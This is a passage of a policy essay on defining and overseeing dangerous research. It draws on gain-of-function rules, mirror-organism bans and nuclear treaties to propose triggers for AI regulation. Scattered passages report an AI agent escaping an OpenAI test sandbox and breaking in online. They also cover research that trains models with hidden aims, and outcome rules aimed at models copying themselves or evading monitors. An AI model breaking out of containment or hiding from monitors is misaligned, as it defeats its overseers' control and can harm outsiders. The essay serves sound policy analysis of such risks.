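Forecasts of total catastrophe vary even more. In a tournament the same institute ran in 2022, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median generalist with an excellent forecasting record put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion barely narrowed the difference.

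Guesses about engineered pandemics have the same weakness. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where the median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than a billion people by 2100. The philosopher Toby Ord later estimated that engineered pandemics were 300 times more likely than natural ones to destroy humanity's future within a century. The long history of natural epidemics helps to limit estimates of their danger, but there are no such records for engineered pandemics, and AI forecasters have the same problem.

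### What to do when nobody knows the number

People draw opposite conclusions from this uncertainty. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted funding to stop until someone produced a rigorous and impartial risk assessment. Anderson-Samways and Acharya use the same reasoning to suggest an AI pause. The argument is strongest when the possible harm is irreversible, because a delay slows progress somewhat, while a pandemic can kill millions of people.

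A pause helps only if someone uses it to collect the missing evidence. Gryphon's eight months of modelling couldn't supply accident records that nobody had kept. Konopinski and his colleagues could set a limit because they understood how hot air loses energy. Nobody has a comparable theory of what a larger AI model will be able to do, so a rule that forbade training until someone proved a limit on its abilities might be impossible to satisfy and could become a permanent ban.

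Kapoor and Narayanan take the opposite view, since they count acting on predicted harm as one sign of an extraordinary measure. They are right that an official shouldn't close a laboratory or a company because of a number that could be wrong by a factor of a million. But that doubt applies as much to the reassuring figure of 33 billion years as to the high estimate for Rotterdam. A rule that waits for solid numbers also rewards developers for not collecting them.

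Officials do better to choose measures that make sense across most of the plausible range of risk estimates, so that they don't have to rely on a particular forecast. Checking that a sample is dead before it leaves the building takes little effort and is worthwhile whether the laboratory's pandemic risk is one in ten thousand or one in ten million. Cutting an AI agent's access to the live internet during a test of its hacking skills is likewise easy and worthwhile whether the risk is high or low.

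Regulators can also set limits on the conditions in which the work is done instead of on the hazard, as in a safety case based on containment. An inspector can check these limits even if nobody can say how capable a new model will be. The September escape at OpenAI is a reason for caution, because containment can be trusted only as far as people have tried to break it.

Supporters of a ban on a whole class of model also have to show that the danger remains unacceptable after reasonable containment. The present numbers aren't enough to prove or disprove this, so the case for such a ban depends heavily on how people weigh a small, unmeasured chance of an enormous loss.

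### Evidence that would narrow the gap

The cheapest way to improve risk estimates in biology would be a national record of accidents, near misses and hours worked with each pathogen. Ritterson and Casagrande recommend following the example of American aviation. In 1974 an airliner crashed near Washington and killed 92 people. United Airlines had warned its own pilots after a near miss with the same cause a few weeks earlier, but other airlines didn't get the warning. The government then created a system that let pilots report mistakes without blame, and by the 2010s the accident rate had fallen to about a third of its early-1970s level. Better aircraft and training probably helped too. Ritterson and Casagrande thought that 5 million dollars a year, about 0.1 per cent of the infectious disease institute's budget, would pay for useful biosafety research and record-keeping.

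Unannounced drills could measure how quickly laboratories detect an exposure and isolate the worker, which would replace Fouchier's assumed factor of 100 with an observed one.

AI companies could publish similar records of how many training and test runs they carry out, what internet access those runs have, and how many lead to unauthorised actions. Outside teams could run the same escape tests on each new model and each improved sandbox to see whether containment is improving faster than the models' ability to defeat it.

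Developers could also forecast a model's capabilities before training it and deposit the forecast with an outside body. Comparing forecasts with later tests over several generations of models would show how far a regulator could rely on such forecasts when deciding whether to allow a training run. If models kept exceeding the top of the predicted range, as Castle Bravo's yield did, the regulator would need to require safeguards for a much more capable model than the developer expected.

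## Can dangerous research be defined and overseen?

American officials have been trying to define dangerous biological research since the 1970s, and since 2012 they have rewritten the definition every few years. Each version fixed a fault in an earlier one but usually had a fault of its own. A rule can apply because of the technique a researcher uses, the organism involved, the result the researcher expects, or the harm that result could do, and anyone writing similar rules for AI would face the same kind of choice.

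The phrase "gain of function" is too broad to define dangerous research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) applies it even to mutations that happen in nature. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found about 7,000 papers from 2000 to mid-2022 that met its criteria for gain-of-function research or for loss-of-function research, which weakens a pathogen. Most never caused a public dispute.

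### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Some feared that a harmless gut bacterium carrying foreign genes might cause disease. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. They agreed to match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and to leave the most dangerous ones undone for the time being.

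NIH, the main funder of American biomedical research, turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and banned a few types of experiment. Within three years NIH began to relax them, because experience suggested that most gene splicing was safer than scientists had feared.

The guidelines were flawed because they applied only to research that used a particular technique. A scientist who spliced a harmless gene into a harmless bacterium had to follow them, while one who grew a deadly natural virus did not. NIH is only now changing this. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes a policy for all laboratory research on biohazards, including natural agents that cause human disease. The policy would cover all such projects at any institution that receives NIH money, even those NIH does not fund. Institutions would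 also have to report every incident at BSL-3 or BSL-4, including possible exposures, according to NIH's comparison of the old and proposed rules (2026). The public comment period closed on 19 October, and NIH has yet to issue a final version.

### Bird flu and a list of 15 agents

The 1976 guidelines dealt with accidents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, officials worried more about misuse. In 2004 a National Research Council committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as those that would make a vaccine ineffective. The government set up an advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), but had no general rule requiring such a review until 2012.

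The ferret experiments exposed that gap. The teams in Rotterdam and Wisconsin wanted to learn whether H5N1 bird flu could become able to spread between mammals, and they had finished the work before the board considered it. In December 2011 the board asked two journals to leave out details. In March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers, it unanimously supported publishing the Wisconsin paper and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the Rotterdam paper. Even after seeing the finished results, a third of the experts objected to publishing one of the papers. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to stop such work, and Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that they resumed in January 2013.

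Anthony Fauci, whose institute funded much of this research, argued in 2012 that its benefits outweighed its risks because a pandemic was more likely to start in nature. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic, objects that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis at the time. He points out in *The Fauci factor* that the government commissioned the Gryphon assessment only after the controversy had begun.

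The first binding policy, issued in March 2012, covered dual-use research of concern, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could directly misuse to cause serious harm. According to Akst's *Risky Research Review*, agencies had to review all the studies they funded on any of 15 pathogens and toxins. A study qualified if it used a listed agent and fell into one of seven kinds of experiment. A second policy, in September 2014, required scientists to alert their own institutions to such work, according to The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released*.

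A list of microbes is easy to apply, because biologists know which microbes they work with. But this list left out the SARS virus, which had leaked from laboratories in 2003 and 2004.

### The funding pause and the three reviews

In October 2014, after a summer of accidents at the CDC, the White House stopped new federal funding for some experiments on flu and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS. Restrictions had previously depended on which microbe was studied, but the pause also depended on the expected result. It covered work that scientists could reasonably expect to make these viruses more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals.

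The definition used for the gain-of-function pause was too broad. The pause affected around 20 projects, some of which aimed to develop a mouse for testing MERS treatments. That work involved making the virus more harmful to a mammal, so it met the definition even though it was meant to help patients. NIH later exempted several projects.

The government used the pause to study the question. NSABB's *Framework for Conducting Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Research* (2015) set out how to weigh the risks and benefits, and Gryphon's report followed. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause and introduced a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". The framework covered experiments that would produce a pathogen likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. It exempted vaccine production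 and the tracking of natural strains.

By late 2022 the department's panel had reviewed only three projects. Perhaps few American scientists wanted to do work this dangerous, or perhaps some dangerous projects went unreviewed because the definition didn't cover them or officials didn't refer them. It's impossible to tell from the number alone, because the panel saw only what NIH sent it.

The best-known dispute concerned a project that NIH funded through EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit organisation, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The project aimed to learn which bat coronaviruses might threaten people. NIH judged that the work fell outside the pause and the framework because nobody had shown that these viruses infected humans. In one experiment, mice became sicker than the scientists expected. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had broken the terms of its grant by not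 reporting this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said that the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have started the pandemic.

Members of Congress argued for years about whether NIH had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Both sides could claim to be right because critics used the term's ordinary meaning and officials used the framework's definition. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) reviews how the official terms changed from "gain-of-function research of concern" to "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens".

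COVID-19 exposed another fault, because it kills a small share of those it infects yet spread so easily that it killed millions. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that the government's advisers wanted to extend reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate. *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* adds that a virus doesn't need to be highly contagious to cause a pandemic either. Early in each of the last four flu pandemics, each case infected fewer than two other people on average. The article also criticises the framework for giving officials criteria for approving projects but giving universities and scientists no guidance on how to recognise projects that needed review.

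In October 2022 researchers at Boston University published an experiment meant to show why the Omicron variant of COVID-19 was milder than earlier strains. Critics called it gain-of-function research. The university replied that the study had no federal funding and so fell outside the rules, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

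### The 2024 policy and the executive order

In May 2024 the White House issued rules that combined a longer list of agents with a separate category for pathogens that an experiment might make capable of causing a pandemic. The second category no longer required high virulence, so a pathogen that caused moderate disease could qualify if it was likely to spread uncontrollably. University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal from the previous year.

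The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who co-wrote the 2014 estimate of pandemic deaths, gave the policy an A minus. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) report that he found it clearer and more specific than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public would get no detailed information about the risky projects.

The policy was never tested. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the White House science office to replace it within 120 days and halted federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. Some scientists welcomed the order, Lipsitch cautiously. Others, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, thought its wording was vague and so broad that it could stop useful, low-risk studies.

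The replacement policy came more than ten months late. Kuiken (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, wrote in July that the old policies still governed research. NIH had issued its own instructions in June, which the University of Maine passed on to its researchers. NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects run by foreign organisations in "countries of concern" or in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend all other such projects.

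The table sets out how the trigger changed.

| Year | Trigger | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Use of recombinant DNA | Ignored natural pathogens |
| 2012 | One of 15 agents, in one of seven kinds of experiment | Missed unlisted agents such as the SARS virus |
| 2014 | Flu, SARS or MERS viruses expected to become more harmful or contagious in mammals | Caught work on treatments |
| 2017 | Pathogen expected to be both highly virulent and uncontrollable | Could miss a virus with a low fatality rate |
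| 2024 | A longer list, or an expected ability to cause a pandemic | Replaced before anyone could judge it |
| 2026 | Any agent, one of seven outcomes and serious consequences | Depends on unquantified judgements |

### The July 2026 policy

The policy of 20 July 2026 abandons lists as its main method. Research counts as DGOF if it passes two tests. It must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes:

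1. The agent does more harm.
2. Immunity or vaccines protect less well against it.
3. It resists treatment or prevention, or is harder to detect.
4. It becomes more stable, more contagious or easier to disperse.
5. It infects different species or different tissues.
6. People, animals or plants become more susceptible to it.
7. An eradicated or extinct agent exists again.

The research must also be capable of significant harm to society, which can mean harm to public health, farming, the economy, national security or the environment. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson traces most of the seven outcomes to the Fink committee's 2004 report and praises the policy for reviving them.

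The seven outcomes are broad enough to cover adapting a human virus to mice to test a vaccine, because this changes which species the virus infects. Whether the government bans such work therefore depends almost entirely on the second test.

Research that "could potentially" have one of the seven outcomes, and could also seriously harm society, is "potential DGOF" and can still get federal money after a review. Under the policy, research has the potential for an outcome if experts would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. The policy gives no number for "non-trivial" or for the "substantial risk" that leads to a ban. Fouchier and his critics disagreed by a factor of millions about the risk of the same kind of experiment, so two well-informed reviewers could easily put one project in different categories.

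A proposal passes through these steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project is DGOF or potential DGOF and attests to the answer in writing. An official at the university certifies that the application is truthful.
2. If the project may be either, the scientist and a university committee of at least five experts analyse its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding it, they also write a plan for reducing the risks.
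3. A single independent body, serving all federal agencies, reviews the project and sends the agency a recommendation, if possible within 90 days. In emergencies it should take no more than 30.
4. After an agency funds the work, the university committee checks it at least once a year. If it appears to have become DGOF, the scientist must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The same penalty can apply to a scientist who fails to recognise that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research. Universities also risk claims under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from those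 who knowingly mislead it.

The risk plan has a narrower purpose than in earlier policies, because it must change the experiment so that it never becomes dangerous. Under the 2017 framework, officials could approve a dangerous experiment if its benefits justified it and the laboratory was good enough. But according to a footnote in the new policy, officials should weigh any contribution to vaccines or treatments against the possible harm. The policy does not make clear whether a large enough benefit could exempt a project that met the rest of the definition.

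### Mirror organisms

The policy counts creating "mirror organisms" as an example of making an agent more harmful. Nobody has made one. Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but living things use only one form of each. Their proteins are made of left-handed amino acids and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would have both reversed.

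In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium might be extremely dangerous. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so people, animals and plants might all have weak defences against it. The viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. The scientists thought making one would take at least a decade and recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed it would be safe.

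No list of known agents could have covered this hazard. The government acted on a theoretical argument, without waiting for an accident, which makes its action a clearer precedent than anything in the Select Agent Program for people who want to forbid a dangerous AI before it exists.

But a mirror organism is unusually easy to define. A chemist can tell which of the two mirror-image forms a molecule has, and the ban still lets researchers make individual mirror molecules, which might become long-lasting medicines. No industry depends on mirror life, so the ban disrupts little. Superintelligence has no comparable physical property to test for, and the companies closest to it are developing products that millions of people already use.

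### Work outside the ban

The ban covers only federal funding. According to the policy, stopping all DGOF research would take a new law. A university that accepts federal money for life sciences must look for privately funded DGOF work on its premises and report it every year. A company that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar checks, though not adopting them might affect its chances of getting government money later.

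Executive Order 14292 calls for a separate strategy on research without federal funding, according to the CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* lists expanding oversight to some of that research as an option. It also describes the Risky Research Review Act, a bill that would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board. States can act on their own, and Florida has already prohibited some of this work, according to CIDRAP's *Expert recommendations on gain-of-function research aim to boost safety, transparency*.

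The policy doesn't ban purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on a government list of concern. A scientist may design a new form of a pathogen with software, but the rules apply once she plans to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

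This is a sensible line if the only danger is infection, because a file can't infect anyone. But the policy also counts "an information hazard", meaning dangerous knowledge, among the harms to society that can make research DGOF, and a design for a worse virus might be one. The government is relying partly on a later barrier. From July 2027, NIH grantees must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes for its researchers.

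### Delays, costs and objections

The policy gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review body and 120 days, until 17 November, to publish guidance. The government appears not to have announced that the body exists. In November, Harvard Medical School still had the policy on its watchlist and advised institutions to watch for guidance. The list's newest entry is dated 16 November, the day before the guidance deadline, so it can't show whether agencies met that deadline. Agencies may also claim they have until January 2027, because another part of the policy allows 180 days for implementation guidance.

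The delay matters because the old suspension continues until both are in place. NIH suspended dozens of projects in the summer of 2025, including studies of tuberculosis. Its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed in July that projects flagged under the 2025 notices would stay paused. Some research teams have therefore waited more than a year for a body that could decide whether their work is dangerous.

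The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects that the policy defines its categories broadly and would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, ASM's Allen Segal argues for spending on better facilities and training instead. This is a good argument about experiments whose main danger is an ordinary laboratory accident, but a weaker one about experiments that could start a pandemic, because training reduces mistakes without eliminating them.

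Even supporters of tighter rules complain about the wording. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, says possible applications of the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Scientists have incentives both to overstate and to understate the danger of their work. One who wrongly declares a project harmless risks five years without federal money, but one who declares it potentially dangerous faces months of review and may lose the grant to a competitor. Her university also has to pay for the paperwork. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, a law firm's summary, stresses that institutions must check all their life sciences research, including work nobody suspects is risky.

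Critics also expect work to move abroad or to private laboratories. The Boston University study shows that privately funded work can escape the rules, but not that anyone switched funders to avoid them. There is little public evidence on how much research has moved. If a lot has, the ban could mean the same experiments continue with less American oversight. The annual reports on privately funded work might reveal a shift to private funding within American universities but would miss moves to companies or foreign laboratories.

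The government can claim that it has stopped some risky work, but it can't yet say how much risk that removed because it hasn't published an assessment of the suspended projects. If most of them were like the MERS mouse studies of 2014, the public gained little safety and lost some useful medical research.

### The AI equivalent of a gain-of-function experiment

Three activities in AI development could count as the equivalent of a gain-of-function experiment. A company might train a larger model, give a model a harmful trait in order to study it, or test a model with its safeguards switched off.

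Training a larger model resembles gain-of-function research because it can produce abilities that nobody intended. A model that writes better software will usually also be better at finding security flaws. Under the American test, a frontier training run would almost always carry a substantial risk of the first outcome, greater harm. It might also produce counterparts of the other outcomes, such as a model that evades detection or spreads to new machines.

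The seven outcomes filter out most biology research, since a study of plant roots or cancer cells will seldom meet any of them, but they would filter out almost nothing in frontier AI. An AI regulator would therefore have to rely on the second test, whether the result could seriously harm society, which experts find the hardest question to answer.

Deliberately giving a model harmful traits is closer to the literal meaning of gain of function. Researchers call such systems "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden aim and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The Centre for Future Generations likens this kind of work to gain-of-function research.

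Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, to see what a criminal might achieve with it. It concluded that even this version fell below its "High" level of risk. Fouchier's reasoning was similar when he experimented on H5N1 to learn how it might evolve in nature. OpenAI had the better argument, because a criminal with the weights could repeat almost exactly what OpenAI did, while a ferret experiment may be a poor guide to how a virus evolves in the wild.

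A ban on giving models harmful traits would stop some research that might make AI safer, without restricting ordinary training. The danger of such an experiment depends mostly on the model. A hidden aim in a small model on an isolated computer threatens nobody, but the same aim in the most capable model, with access to the internet, could be a serious hazard.

Of the three activities, only testing without safeguards clearly harmed outsiders in 2026. But the ExploitGym test behind the July break-in didn't give OpenAI's models a new function. The biological equivalent is taking a dangerous strain out of its safety cabinet. Biosafety rules on containment cover that, but a definition of gain-of-function research could miss it.

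Training also contributed to the July attack, and the American policy has a useful feature for such cases that most AI rules lack. It applies to research that "achieves" a dangerous outcome, whatever the intent, and requires the scientist to stop immediately and report within 24 hours. Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have had to halt and report when its staff saw an agent get online in late May.

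### Compute, capabilities, lists and outcomes

Several AI laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, to decide which developers have duties. A developer can estimate this number before training starts. For example, if each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and the training software keeps it busy 40 per cent of the time, 25,000 chips perform 10^19 useful operations a second. They would reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days.

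The great advantage of measuring compute is that an outsider can check the total against a data centre's records. No instrument in a biology laboratory gives a comparable measure of risk, so biologists have to start with the scientist's own opinion of her work. But compute measures the effort that went into a model. Like the 1976 trigger, it reflects how something was made and is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

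Compute thresholds also become outdated as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, after two years a run of about 1.1 × 10^25 operations would produce an ability that once took 10^26. Regulators also have to decide whether to count the computing a developer used to create training data, or to train a larger model from which a smaller one learned.

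Capability thresholds are more closely tied to the hazard. A test can measure whether a model is able to break into a well-defended network, for example, which is something people fear. But the results can mislead, and the developer has to at least partly train the model before testing it. Anthropic's original policy tried to narrow the gap between training and testing by requiring new tests whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, even in the middle of a training run. Such checkpoints limit how far a model can advance between tests, provided that its abilities don't jump suddenly.

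A list of forbidden AI systems would have the same fault as the list of 15 agents. A rule based on expected outcomes could name results such as a model copying itself to outside computers or hiding from its monitors. This would work well when a company deliberately sought such a result, but when the result was only possible, whether the rule applied would depend on the company's forecast.

| Trigger | In pathogen research | In AI | Earliest point of use | Main fault |
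|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method or scale | Recombinant DNA | Training compute | Before training | Measures effort, not danger |
| List | 15 agents | Named models or types of system | Before work on a known system | Misses anything new |
| Expected outcome | Risk of one of seven results | Risk of self-copying or evading monitors | Before training | Relies on the developer's forecast |
| Measured ability | Dangerous result in an experiment | Capability test | Partway through training | Tests can mislead |
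| Conditions of work | Biosafety level | Internet access, safeguards and monitoring | Before each test | Doesn't limit what the model can do |

A regulator could combine several of these triggers. It would first use compute to pick out the small number of training runs that deserve attention. The developer would then forecast what the model might be able to do, much as a scientist attests to the nature of her experiment, and tests during training would check the forecast. The results would determine how strictly the company had to isolate the model. Each trigger would make up for a weakness in another, although the first step could still miss a small but dangerous model.

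### Signs that a definition works

If a definition is clear, independent reviewers should agree about what it covers. Nobody seems to have tested this for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. Officials could do so cheaply by giving the same 100 proposals to two panels and comparing their answers.

They would have to allow for luck. If each panel flags 10 proposals at random, the panels will agree on about 82 of the 100, mostly because both wave the same harmless ones through. Suppose they actually agree on 90. Statisticians compare the improvement on chance with the largest possible improvement:

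(90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) ≈ 0.44

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A score of 0.44 would be poor for a rule that can cut off a scientist's funding for five years.

Recent experience suggests that agreement among reviewers might be low. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people had tried to use its models for worrying biological work. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* recounts the reaction in the scientific press. People with backgrounds in security and public health tended to see serious danger, while academics tended to play it down, and one virologist called the work basic research. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which both experts and AI systems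 could use in reviews. Clearer criteria should raise agreement, though reviewers could still agree on a wrong answer.

Audits can measure how many dangerous projects a definition misses. Suppose scientists have wrongly declared ten projects harmless, and the review body checks a random quarter of all projects declared harmless. The chance that it picks none of the ten is about 0.75^10, or 6 per cent. This is a strong test if auditors can recognise dangerous projects, but the policy permits audits without requiring them.

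The number of false alarms also matters. If the review body clears nearly every project and those projects prove harmless, the definition is too broad or scientists are flagging work out of fear. Officials should publish how long each review took, since delaying a harmless project for a year does almost as much damage as refusing it. Counting the work that moved to private or foreign laboratories would show whether the ban had reduced dangerous research or just relocated it.

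AI regulators can test a proposed definition against past incidents. A compute threshold might have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI wouldn't have learned from it that the sandbox was unsafe. A rule triggered by conditions, such as a capable hacking agent running without safeguards or close monitoring, would have applied throughout the test. The regulator would also have to check the definition against the many tests that ended harmlessly, because a definition could catch the July attack simply by flagging every test.

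## Can rival states restrain weapons development?

Rival states have restrained some weapons work, mostly by monitoring materials, factories and tests rather than research. Weapons development was harder to restrain than pathogen research because the developer was the state itself. It worked in secret, expected a rival to overtake it if it stopped, and had no higher authority that could refuse it a licence.

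AI companies are private, so a government can regulate them much as it regulates laboratories. But many opponents of strict limits, including Borelli, say that slowing down would be futile unless China did too. The history of weapons research is the best evidence on whether rival states can overcome that problem.

| Control | What it limits | Who checks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Private ownership of fissile material; sharing of nuclear information | American officials | Controlled Americans but not rivals |
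| Baruch Plan, 1946 | All dangerous nuclear work by states | An international owner | Never adopted |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Other states, from a distance | Most testing moved underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Bombs in states that didn't yet have them | International inspectors | Nine states have bombs today |
| One-point safety, 1968 | Warheads that an accident could set off | The designers | No accidental nuclear explosion |
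| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling | Nobody | The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use | International inspectors | Declared stocks destroyed, but some states cheated |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1996 | All nuclear explosions | A worldwide network of sensors | Not in force, though the network works |

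### State ownership and secrecy

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. It created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the US government ownership of all fissile material and nearly all the plants that made it. It also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, a principle lawyers call "born secret". Anyone who passed on such information to harm the United States could face the death penalty.

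The Act controlled nuclear work from the stage of materials and ideas, but it restrained citizens and allies rather than the government. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of nuclear diplomacy between 1944 and 1951, reports that the number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

Secrecy delayed rivals less than American officials had hoped. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, with help from spies inside the American project. Britain, which had worked on the wartime bomb and lost access to American research under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, tested its own in 1952. The US government had also helped the Soviet effort by mistake when it published the Smyth Report, a semi-technical account of how the bomb worked, days after the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime project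 and usually insisted on secrecy, supported publication because he thought the report would be of little use to Moscow. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a poor model for overseeing AI development. A government that owned the best models and kept them secret would have to exclude outsiders such as METR's evaluators. The Atomic Energy Commission also had to both promote nuclear technology and regulate its safety, which was part of the reason Congress split it up in 1974. Congress had already moved towards a system more like AI licensing in 1954, when it let private companies own and run reactors with the commission's permission.

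### The Baruch Plan

A few months before the Act, a group of advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer had proposed something far more ambitious. They thought inspections alone could not stop a country from building bombs, since a reactor for electricity and a reactor for weapons use much of the same equipment. Their plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, worked as follows:

1. A new United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own every mine, refinery and plant that produced fissile material.
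2. It would do all the dangerous work itself, including research on weapons.
3. Countries could run power stations on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or made useless for bombs.
4. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages, after the authority had started work.

International ownership would have made cheating easier to recognise, because a country running its own uranium mine would be breaking the rules whatever the uranium was for. The advisers also wanted to spread the authority's plants among several countries, so that no country would have all of them if the system collapsed. But Zaidi and Dafoe note that fissile material can't be denatured in the way the advisers assumed.

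Enforcement would have relied mainly on openness and cooperation, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan, made it harsher by promising swift punishment for violators and removing the power of the Security Council's permanent members to veto that punishment. The version he presented on 14 June 1946 (Williams 2005) also left most mining to private companies.

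Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons, which only the United States had, and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws.

Each side asked the other to go first. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only "two cards", American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Baruch's plan required it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. If the United States then left the agreement, it would keep its bombs and know much more about its rival.

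Even a fairer sequence might have failed. Inspectors would have needed wide access to assure Washington that no secret programme existed, but Soviet leaders thought such access would endanger their country. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring system that would have satisfied both governments.

Support for international control was also weak in Washington. The bomb made up for a smaller American army in Europe, and many officials thought the American lead in atomic weapons would last. Groves likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to a car. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan that December, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

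The episode is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe warn, so it can't show that international ownership of a dangerous technology always fails. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) applies the history to superintelligence and concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than one powerful monopoly. The later nuclear treaties support that view. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, which wants limits on AI, takes the failure as a sign of how strongly countries resist giving up sovereignty, and suggests designing AI agreements that make giving it up easier.

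### Limits on tests

The treaties that followed dealt with one step at a time. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check for them. A test in the open air releases radioactive particles that other countries can collect beyond the tester's borders, but in 1963 a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to settle doubtful cases, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

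The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which still allowed underground tests, greatly reduced fallout but hardly slowed weapons development. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests, about 800 of them underground. France and China did not sign the treaty, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several, including the United States and China, have not. But its monitoring network is already running, and its stations monitor ground vibrations, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive gas. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. The first had a yield of less than one kiloton, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

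A ban on nuclear tests limits development because military leaders are reluctant to rely on a complicated warhead design that has never been tested. It can't stop the simplest designs. The United States dropped the Hiroshima bomb without testing that type first.

A training run for a large AI model gives off no comparable signal. It uses a lot of electricity, but so does a data centre answering customers' questions.

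### Counting material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons for the time being and barred all other members from building any. In return, those members could have civilian nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that nobody diverts material from power stations and fuel plants.

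Its basic tool is bookkeeping. For each period, inspectors calculate:

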